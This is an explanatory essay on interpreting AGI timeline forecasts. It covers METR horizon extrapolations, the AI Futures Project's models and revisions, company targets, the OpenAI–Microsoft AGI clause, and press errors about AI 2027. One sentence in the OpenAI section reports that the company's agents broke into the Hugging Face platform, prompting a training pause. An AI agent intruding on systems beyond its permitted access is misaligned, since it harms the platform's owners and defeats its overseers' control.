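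If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, then an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 has to grow by a factor of 645, which is about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and gives a date in mid-2029. At seven months, it takes 65 months and gives late 2031.

Both rates have some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, over the longer run, but at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated it at 4 and 4.5 months. Choosing four months over seven means assuming that the recent pace, rather than the longer-run one, will hold for another nine doublings.

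| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at four months per doubling | Date at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| Three work-years | 10.9 | around the start of 2030 | autumn 2032 |
| Ten work-years | 12.7 | summer 2030 | autumn 2033 |

Requiring three work-years instead of one adds only about six months at the faster rate. Requiring ten adds little more than a year, less than the 28 months between the dates the two growth rates give. Changing the finishing level has a fairly small effect on the date because the growth is exponential. But if no horizon on METR's tasks, however long, would let a company do without its engineers, the formula can't predict when that will happen.

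### What the AI Futures Project's model adds

The AI Futures Project replaces the straight trend with a simulation. Its model tracks "effective compute", training computation adjusted for better software. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the hardware. The modellers set the level of effective compute at which an automated coder becomes possible, then project how effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the contribution of AI itself.

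That last input creates a feedback loop. As AI models become more capable, they take over more coding tasks, which speeds up software research, which produces more capable models. The simulation also gives a later date if data centres or the research workforce grow more slowly. The plain extrapolation includes neither effect. Since August the simulation has also covered the training of the leading AI system, because a better algorithm has no effect until a company has trained a system with it. This change made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely in the simulation.

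The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the required level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will be faster than the last, which can change the forecast enormously. The August version therefore adds two ways to set the level, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

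Lifland and his co-authors prefer uplift, and their simplified version can be worked out by hand. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives him a date about half a year earlier because its doublings get shorter as automation proceeds.

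None of these inputs comes straight from a measurement.

| Input | Evidence available in August 2026 | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift today | 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study; 1.7 for all AI research labour in a private estimate by Greenblatt; 4 in a survey of Anthropic staff | 2 (Kokotajlo) |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | About 3.5 months, from Anthropic staff surveys | 5 months (Kokotajlo) |
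| Uplift at the automated coder | 32 in the full model's median case | 20 (Kokotajlo) |
| Growth of the leading company's revenue | Tenfold a year at Anthropic for several years | Five- to sevenfold a year (all three authors) |
| 80% horizon at the automated coder | None; Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 | One work-year (Kokotajlo, since April) |

The choices are defensible. METR thought its study understated the uplift, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and staff at an AI company may well overestimate it. But the forecast depends heavily on these choices. With the same formula, a current uplift of 1.2 moves the forecast date from May 2028 to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. If uplift doubles every 3.5 months, as the staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027.

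The revenue method requires even more guesswork. The modellers relate the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The modellers then have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the automated coder. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post objected that a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works alone, and that competition can push down prices while capability rises. The modellers acknowledge that other things drive revenue and try to allow for them when choosing their inputs.

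Each forecaster weights the three methods, combines the results and then adjusts the combined forecast by hand. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and reduced it to 60%. The published medians are therefore the forecasters' own views, based mainly on the model.

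### How its dates have moved

| Issued | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – | AI speeds up research less before full automation than the *AI 2027* model assumed |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – | Newer METR data, a faster trend and, for Kokotajlo, a lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Two new methods, which agreed with the old one |

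All the dates are medians for the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The April update reversed part of that delay. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because of new measurements and further analysis of the old ones. He also changed his mind about what the milestone requires, cutting the required 80% horizon from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Those two changes alone would bring the plain extrapolation forward by almost two years, which is more than his median moved.

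The August forecasts explicitly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project had not been consistent about this before, and some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite of what its supporting documents did. So a small part of the change between April and August could come from forecasters answering a different question. A reader who expects a slowdown would need to add time to the August dates.

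The three also disagree more about late dates than you can tell from their medians. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for the automated coder is April 2030, Halstead's is January 2050 and Lifland's is October 2070, even though they share a model and have discussed it at length. One of the other two wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that his biggest remaining difference with Kokotajlo was probably "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

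In November the group revised its forecasts again, drawing on new evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rather than from time horizons. The assessment followed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

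In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI had by then sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder, so the date forecast in November does not belong in the table above.

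One of their new methods keeps the August model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7. The remaining futures have a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That date deserves little weight, because the August model gave the present less than a 4% chance. The miss may have been bad luck, but the model may also have the wrong structure, and discarding most of its runs doesn't fix that. The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss and reached no strong conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which don't depend on the August model and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

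The evidence is also limited. It concerns one company, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, some informed readers drew conclusions nearly as strong. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

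### What Epoch AI offers

Epoch AI supplies data and models for such forecasts but does not commit to an AGI date of its own. Its best-known timeline model, the Direct Approach, estimates how much training computation a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's. It then projects when developers could afford that much. As with the biological anchors model, users can change the inputs.

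Its review of other people's models, with data up to late 2022, shows why a forecaster might hesitate to choose a single date. Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 47% chance by 2050, while Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model gave it 11%. Davidson ignored the capabilities of current systems, treated AI research since 1956 as a long series of unsuccessful attempts, and estimated how likely the next one was to succeed. His method is cautious by design because it gives a lot of weight to past failures and very little to recent progress.

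Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each model. They gave Cotra's half of the total weight and Davidson's 28%. Averaging all the models with these weights gave a median of 2089, while a similar exercise with judgement-based forecasts gave 2045. Neither year is Epoch AI's own forecast. According to the review, the weights do not necessarily reflect what the staff believed overall, and the choice of averaging method affected the result even more than the weights did.

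### Objections and replies

A sceptic can object that the choice of milestone determines the date. One of the AI Futures Project's readers raised a version of this objection to the uplift method, which measures how much faster humans work with AI's help. The reader argued that an automated coder has to be able to replace human engineers, and that speeding them up, by however much, doesn't show they are unnecessary. Another commenter replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so growing uplift is a fair sign of how close it is to doing all of it.

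The reply works for most of the job. If engineers become 20 times as fast, the work they still do by hand can take at most a twentieth of the time the whole job used to take. But if that work consists of deciding what to build and noticing when the AI has gone wrong, a company that dismissed its engineers would lose all its useful output, while one that gave up AI would work 20 times more slowly. A company that had to choose would therefore keep its engineers. Whether an uplift of 20 amounts to an automated coder depends on whether the remaining work is merely slow to automate or indispensable, which can't be determined from a trend in uplift.

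Self-reported uplift is also an unreliable measure. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. In Kokotajlo's simple formula, an uplift of 12 would leave less than one doubling to go. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, was limiting progress.

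Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models among the field's main weaknesses, and recommend the kind of adversarial testing that climate models and economic projections receive. The AI Futures Project publishes its model on a website where anyone can change the inputs, so outsiders can check it. The project also says its three methods gave similar dates, which it calls a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness.

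That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and each method relies on the same projections of effective compute. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his. In November, reality differed sharply from the model, and the methods' agreement had given no sign that it would.

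The objection backed by the most data is that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI does inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his view of AI's current ability. In October 2026, agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, whereas eight months earlier METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks.

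The OpenAI figures are less favourable to the objection about the rate of growth. Agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of much slower growth concerns the 80% horizon, which is probably more relevant to a company thinking of doing without its engineers. OpenAI's averages also combine very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

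*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives an even wider range. It predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expects a horizon of hours or days on the same kind of task. A forecaster could therefore place a work-year horizon in the present or far in the future, depending on which task and success rate they chose.

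The modellers accept much of this. In April the AI Futures Project wrote that the METR trend was flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August it preferred uplift, which concerns real work but is harder to measure. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it.

### The inputs to vary first

A reader can test any forecast of this kind by changing one input at a time. The table shows the results for the plain extrapolation. In the starting case, the horizon doubles every four months and reaches one work-year in mid-2029.

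| Change | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months per doubling instead of four | late 2031 | 28 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | early 2031 | 20 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | mid-2028 | 12 months earlier |
| One work-month is enough | spring 2028 | 14 months earlier |
| Horizon on real work is a fifth of the benchmark figure | spring 2030 | 9 months later |
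| Three work-years are necessary | around the start of 2030 | 6 months later |

The first things to check are the growth rate and whether it will change. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only 40 months. The horizon would then become infinite in September 2029, and the forecast date would hardly depend on whether an automated coder needed a horizon of one work-year or a hundred. Because assuming such an acceleration mostly determines the date, a forecaster who does so should explain what will cause it and what evidence there is that it has begun.

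The choice of milestone is the next most important factor, because even at the faster rate, AI would reach year-long tasks more than a year after month-long ones. The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work matters less than the dispute about it suggests, provided that both are improving at the same speed. If performance on real work is improving more slowly, the slower doubling time is the right one to use, which makes the forecast date years later.

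Neither the simulation nor the trend includes a deliberate slowdown, so a reader has to add one separately. By November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on all the leading AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. In any of these calculations, a one-year pause would delay the automated coder by about a year, as much as most of the technical changes in the table would.

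## Reading a date given by an AI company or an investor

AI companies rarely publish a model or a questionnaire with their dates, so readers have to judge from the wording how much the author is claiming. A date may be a forecast, which is what the author believes will happen. It may be a target, which is what a company is trying to achieve, even if it expects to miss. Or it may be a conditional projection, which depends on something else, usually a trend continuing. A date given in an interview can be any of these, but the speaker is improvising and often leaves the milestone vague.

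### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on a national AI plan. The document contains both a forecast and a conditional projection. The forecast, on the first page, is that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by the end of President Trump's term on 20 January 2029.

On the second page Anthropic wrote that, "based on current research trajectories", such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This is a conditional projection, and it would not be wrong even if 2027 passed without powerful AI. "Could" gives no probability, "as soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one, and Anthropic did not specify which trajectories had to continue.

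Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". The term describes a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every digital interface that a human worker uses. The system can also work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. This definition sets a higher intellectual standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it sets no limit on cost and does not require the system to be on sale.

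Anthropic was much firmer in its public announcement of the same submission, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission had given this only as a possibility, and its window had included the rest of 2027. The announcement attributes the date to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. The newsletter Transformer quoted the firmer version in *What AI companies want from Trump*, its digest of the companies' submissions.

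Amodei himself has kept to the cautious form. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027 or the start of 2028. The change is consistent with his earlier statement, because an earliest possible date can keep moving later without ever being wrong. For the same reason, such a date is a poor guide to when he thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive.

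### OpenAI's research targets

OpenAI's best-known dates are targets. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI might totally fail to meet these targets. Journalists still reported the dates as predictions. The Information, a technology news site, called them Pachocki's "very specific prediction", and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described Altman as "predicting" them. A company can sensibly aim for a goal it thinks it has a one in three chance of meeting, so a target alone doesn't show what its managers expect.

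On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. In the same post, it defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completed a fifth of such tasks or nearly all of them. It also sets no limit on human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". The claim may well be true, but OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it.

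OpenAI's target for its automated AI researcher is still March 2028. It describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI behave as its developers intend. This is less demanding than the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect in 2027, and narrower than AGI because it covers a single occupation. OpenAI has not specified how much supervision the system may need, so people could argue in 2028 about whether the company has met its target.

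A target can also slip because the company chooses to wait. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development of systems it cannot adequately safeguard, and in the summer of 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such measures may delay research less than they seem to. When OpenAI tightened security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

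### Hassabis and Musk in conversation

On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave an unusually complete forecast when he put the chance of AGI within five years, by about 2030, at 50%. In a 2026 magazine interview reported by Tom's Guide, he gave 2028 or 2029. If he meant that the chance reaches 50% by then, his median had moved a year or two earlier. But his median may not have moved at all if he meant the most likely years, since the most likely year in such a forecast usually comes before the median. He has kept the same demanding definition of AGI.

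Elon Musk of SpaceXAI usually talks about AI that is smarter than people, without saying how anyone would test for it. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, that is, by mid-2025. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", so the date had hardly changed. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said that this might happen by the end of 2026, and in 2027 at the latest.

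| Who | Milestone | Issued | Date given | Kind of statement | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | March 2025 | By January 2029 | Forecast | No revision announced |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | March 2025 | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Conditional projection | Amodei, January 2026: as little as one to two years away |
| OpenAI | Research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Target | OpenAI declared it met |
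| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Target | Unchanged |
| Hassabis | AGI | July 2025 | 50% by about 2030 | Interview remark | 2028 or 2029 |
| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | 2025 | Social media remark | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

Only Hassabis attached a probability, and because the milestones differ, the dates don't show who is most optimistic.

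### What the companies know

These people are worth listening to despite their loose wording, because they see models months before the public does and can measure how much of their own research AI already carries out. Outsiders see unreleased models mostly by invitation. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) describes its tests of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as partnerships with the developers, and METR typically ran such tests before public release.

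Some of the internal measurements are now public. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. At OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. Until June, the company's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

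These figures are hard to convert into a date. eWeek points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest.

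Outsiders can't check a company's numbers without the records behind them. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded, and counted only the tasks whose outcome that agent could determine. If those tasks are also the easier ones, which seems likely, the published success rates are too high. A researcher with access to the logs could check this by sampling the remaining tasks. METR got closer to such records than most outsiders in its investigation at Anthropic, but the company still removed some material.

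Inside knowledge is most useful for near-term dates that concern the company's own work. An employee who has already used a model due out next spring has evidence about what AI will be able to do then. Insiders at OpenAI or Google DeepMind can't test the models of 2030, so they have to extrapolate like everyone else, though with better data on where AI stands now. They also have money at stake, which is a separate reason for caution.

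### "AGI 2027"

Investors' forecasts can come with even less support. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, ends each year's State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) says in its grading rules that each prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". But one of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight at least name an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents.

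Nathan Benaich, the firm's founder, discusses three of the nine predictions in his launch essay but leaves this one out, and he writes that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated". The prediction may be closer to a slogan than a forecast. Another investor, Sequoia Capital, writes in *AI in 2026* that people in Silicon Valley used to mention "AGI in 2027" casually but had been backing away from that date since June 2025.

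Benaich would have to define AGI before anyone could score the prediction. The 2025 edition, which a Chinese site hosts as *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), says the term has no agreed definition and uses it for machines that could match human intelligence. That description doesn't specify which tasks count, whether the machine has to match an average person or an expert, or how much it may cost to run.

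The deadline is also unclear. The next report will presumably come out in October 2027, as the 2026 edition did in October 2026. A system that appeared that November would make "AGI 2027" true after the report had already graded it. A similar problem arose with a 2025 prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the American elections of 2026. The 2026 edition marked it as partly right a month before the vote.

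Currently, the report's authors also grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat their "partial" grades with suspicion. They give a partial grade to a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. "AGI 2027" sets no specific conditions, so almost any impressive system could earn it a partial grade, worth half a point. The prediction also gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether the authors think AGI in 2027 is nearly certain or only plausible enough to bet on.

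A version that anyone could score might read: "There is a 15% chance that, in a vote held in September 2027, more than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel will agree that AGI exists under the institute's definition." (The 15% is invented, and the institute would have to agree to hold the vote.) Benaich may prefer a lower bar or a different judge, but he would have to specify them before anyone could disagree with a definite claim.

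### When a declaration of AGI moved money

Under a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition works for a mission statement, but two companies could argue for years about when it had been met.

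An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly used a financial test instead. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Under this test, a very profitable chatbot could count as AGI, while a machine that matched people at everything but was too expensive to run might not.

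In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Verification would end the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. In February 2026 both companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they rewrote the deal, and Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

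| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
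| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | With some exceptions, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the payment wording the same way. The announcement supports them on payments, exclusivity and cloud sales, but it doesn't settle whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership again. The main change he described, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, was already part of the April deal, so the April terms are the best guide to the present arrangement.

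The date of a statement therefore affects how to read it. When an OpenAI executive said before April 2026 that AGI was close or had arrived, the remark concerned a question that could decide who received billions of dollars. Such a remark no longer affects what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

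## Tracing a headline back to the forecast

Most people come across a timeline forecast in a news article, and the journalist may have taken it from another news article. Readers can trace a date from the scenario *AI 2027* back to the original forecast because its authors have published a record of what they believed and when, along with a list of the mistakes newspapers made about the scenario.

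### What the year in the title stood for

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research and builds superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and called the scenario their best guess, but also "one of many possible futures".

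The authors' single most likely year (their mode) was 2027, but their medians were later. At first they explained this only in a footnote. They added a note to the opening text on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Alexander had been more open in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the median AGI forecasts of two of AI 2027's five authors. These forecasts use the group's strict definition of AGI, which requires the level of top human experts.

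| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

(The April figures subtract the year and a half by which the AI Futures Project said both medians had moved.)

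Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, but by then the scenario was nearly finished and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work, so the old year stayed in the title. Lifland's median was never 2027, and when drafting began it was eleven years later than the date in the story. Lifland and his co-authors give no medians for Alexander, Larsen or Dean.

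The AI 2027 story as a whole was much less likely than AGI arriving in the year it gave. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Suppose the group gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 (an invented figure) and these goals a 15% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is below 4%, before counting any other detail.

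### The launch and the first readers

The New York Times and Vox both covered the scenario on the day it appeared, according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *AI Futures Project*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, recommended reading the scenario but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

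Introducing Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat had already told listeners that the forecast suggests "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. He kept the uncertainty by saying "may", but "by 2027" sounds like the latest date AGI could arrive. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive after 2027.

### How a change of two and a half years became seven

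On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Within a week or so, newspapers reported that *AI 2027*'s author had postponed his forecast. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* and eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) both gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence.

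The year in the scenario's title and 2034 refer to different things, which explains most of the apparent seven-year delay.

| Step | From | To | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' most likely year gives way to Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo changes his mind between April 2025 and January 2026 | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Superintelligence takes the place of AGI, and Lifland's settings take the place of Kokotajlo's | December 2030 | 2034 | about 3½ years |

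The 2034 in the last row very probably came from the default setting on the model's website. The site let visitors choose whose assumptions to use, and it opened with Lifland's until after the articles came out. Lifland and colleagues complain that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the default dates as Kokotajlo's view.

Even the change of two and a half years had mostly happened before the newspapers reported the delay in January. Kokotajlo had put his AGI median around the end of 2029 in August 2025, and around 2030 in November. It moved by perhaps half a year between November and January.

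The Independent also got the reason for the revision wrong. It presented Kokotajlo's remark on X that things "seem to be going somewhat slower" than in the scenario as his explanation of the new model, but Lifland and colleagues date that remark to November, before the model came out. The AI Futures Project attributed the later dates mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, which it said had changed its views more than the new evidence had. Because the revision was mostly a correction to the model, a reader can learn little from it about whether AI is slowing down.

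Some headlines changed the event as well as the date. Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and humanity dies out around 2030 in only one of the two endings. The warning in The Independent's headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who had no part in the forecast and told the newspaper that he disagreed with the forecast's timeline. He said AI could be the last technology humans build if nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline left out that condition and attached his warning to the "doom timeline".

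The authors share the blame. They titled the scenario with a year but explained what the year meant only in a footnote, and they admit that they did not report their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. Their model also produces several dates for the same event. One comes from a single run with every input set to its median. Another is the median result of thousands of runs with varying inputs. Journalists compared the first kind of date with the old modal year.

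The two kinds of median date can be far apart. Suppose two obstacles must be overcome, one after the other, before AGI, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six (invented figures again). The median for each is one year, so a run with median inputs gives a total of two years. But both obstacles take one year in only 36% of runs. In the rest, at least one takes six years, and the median total across all runs is seven years.

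The authors have since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. A commenter on their post suggested they also adopt a standard vocabulary in which words such as "likely" stand for fixed ranges of probability. That might help with other forecasts, but it would not have prevented these errors, because the journalists mostly picked the wrong number or misattributed it.

### An old revision as news in October 2026

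Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier in the updates of April and August 2026. Nevertheless, on 12 October, Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Comparing the article with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own posts shows what can be lost when a forecast is reported in the news.

| What Voss wrote | What the authors had published | What went wrong |
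|---|---|---|
| AGI is now due in 2034 (headline) | Kokotajlo's AGI median was December 2030 | The milestone: lower down, Voss gives 2034 for superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo revised his median "from 2027 to 2034" | It went from 2028 to December 2030 | The statistic: 2027 was the modal year |
| His estimate for autonomous coding is the early 2030s | Kokotajlo said late 2029; Lifland said early 2032 | The person: this was Lifland's view |
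| The causes were slow progress and practical limits on scaling | Mostly changes to the model | The reason |
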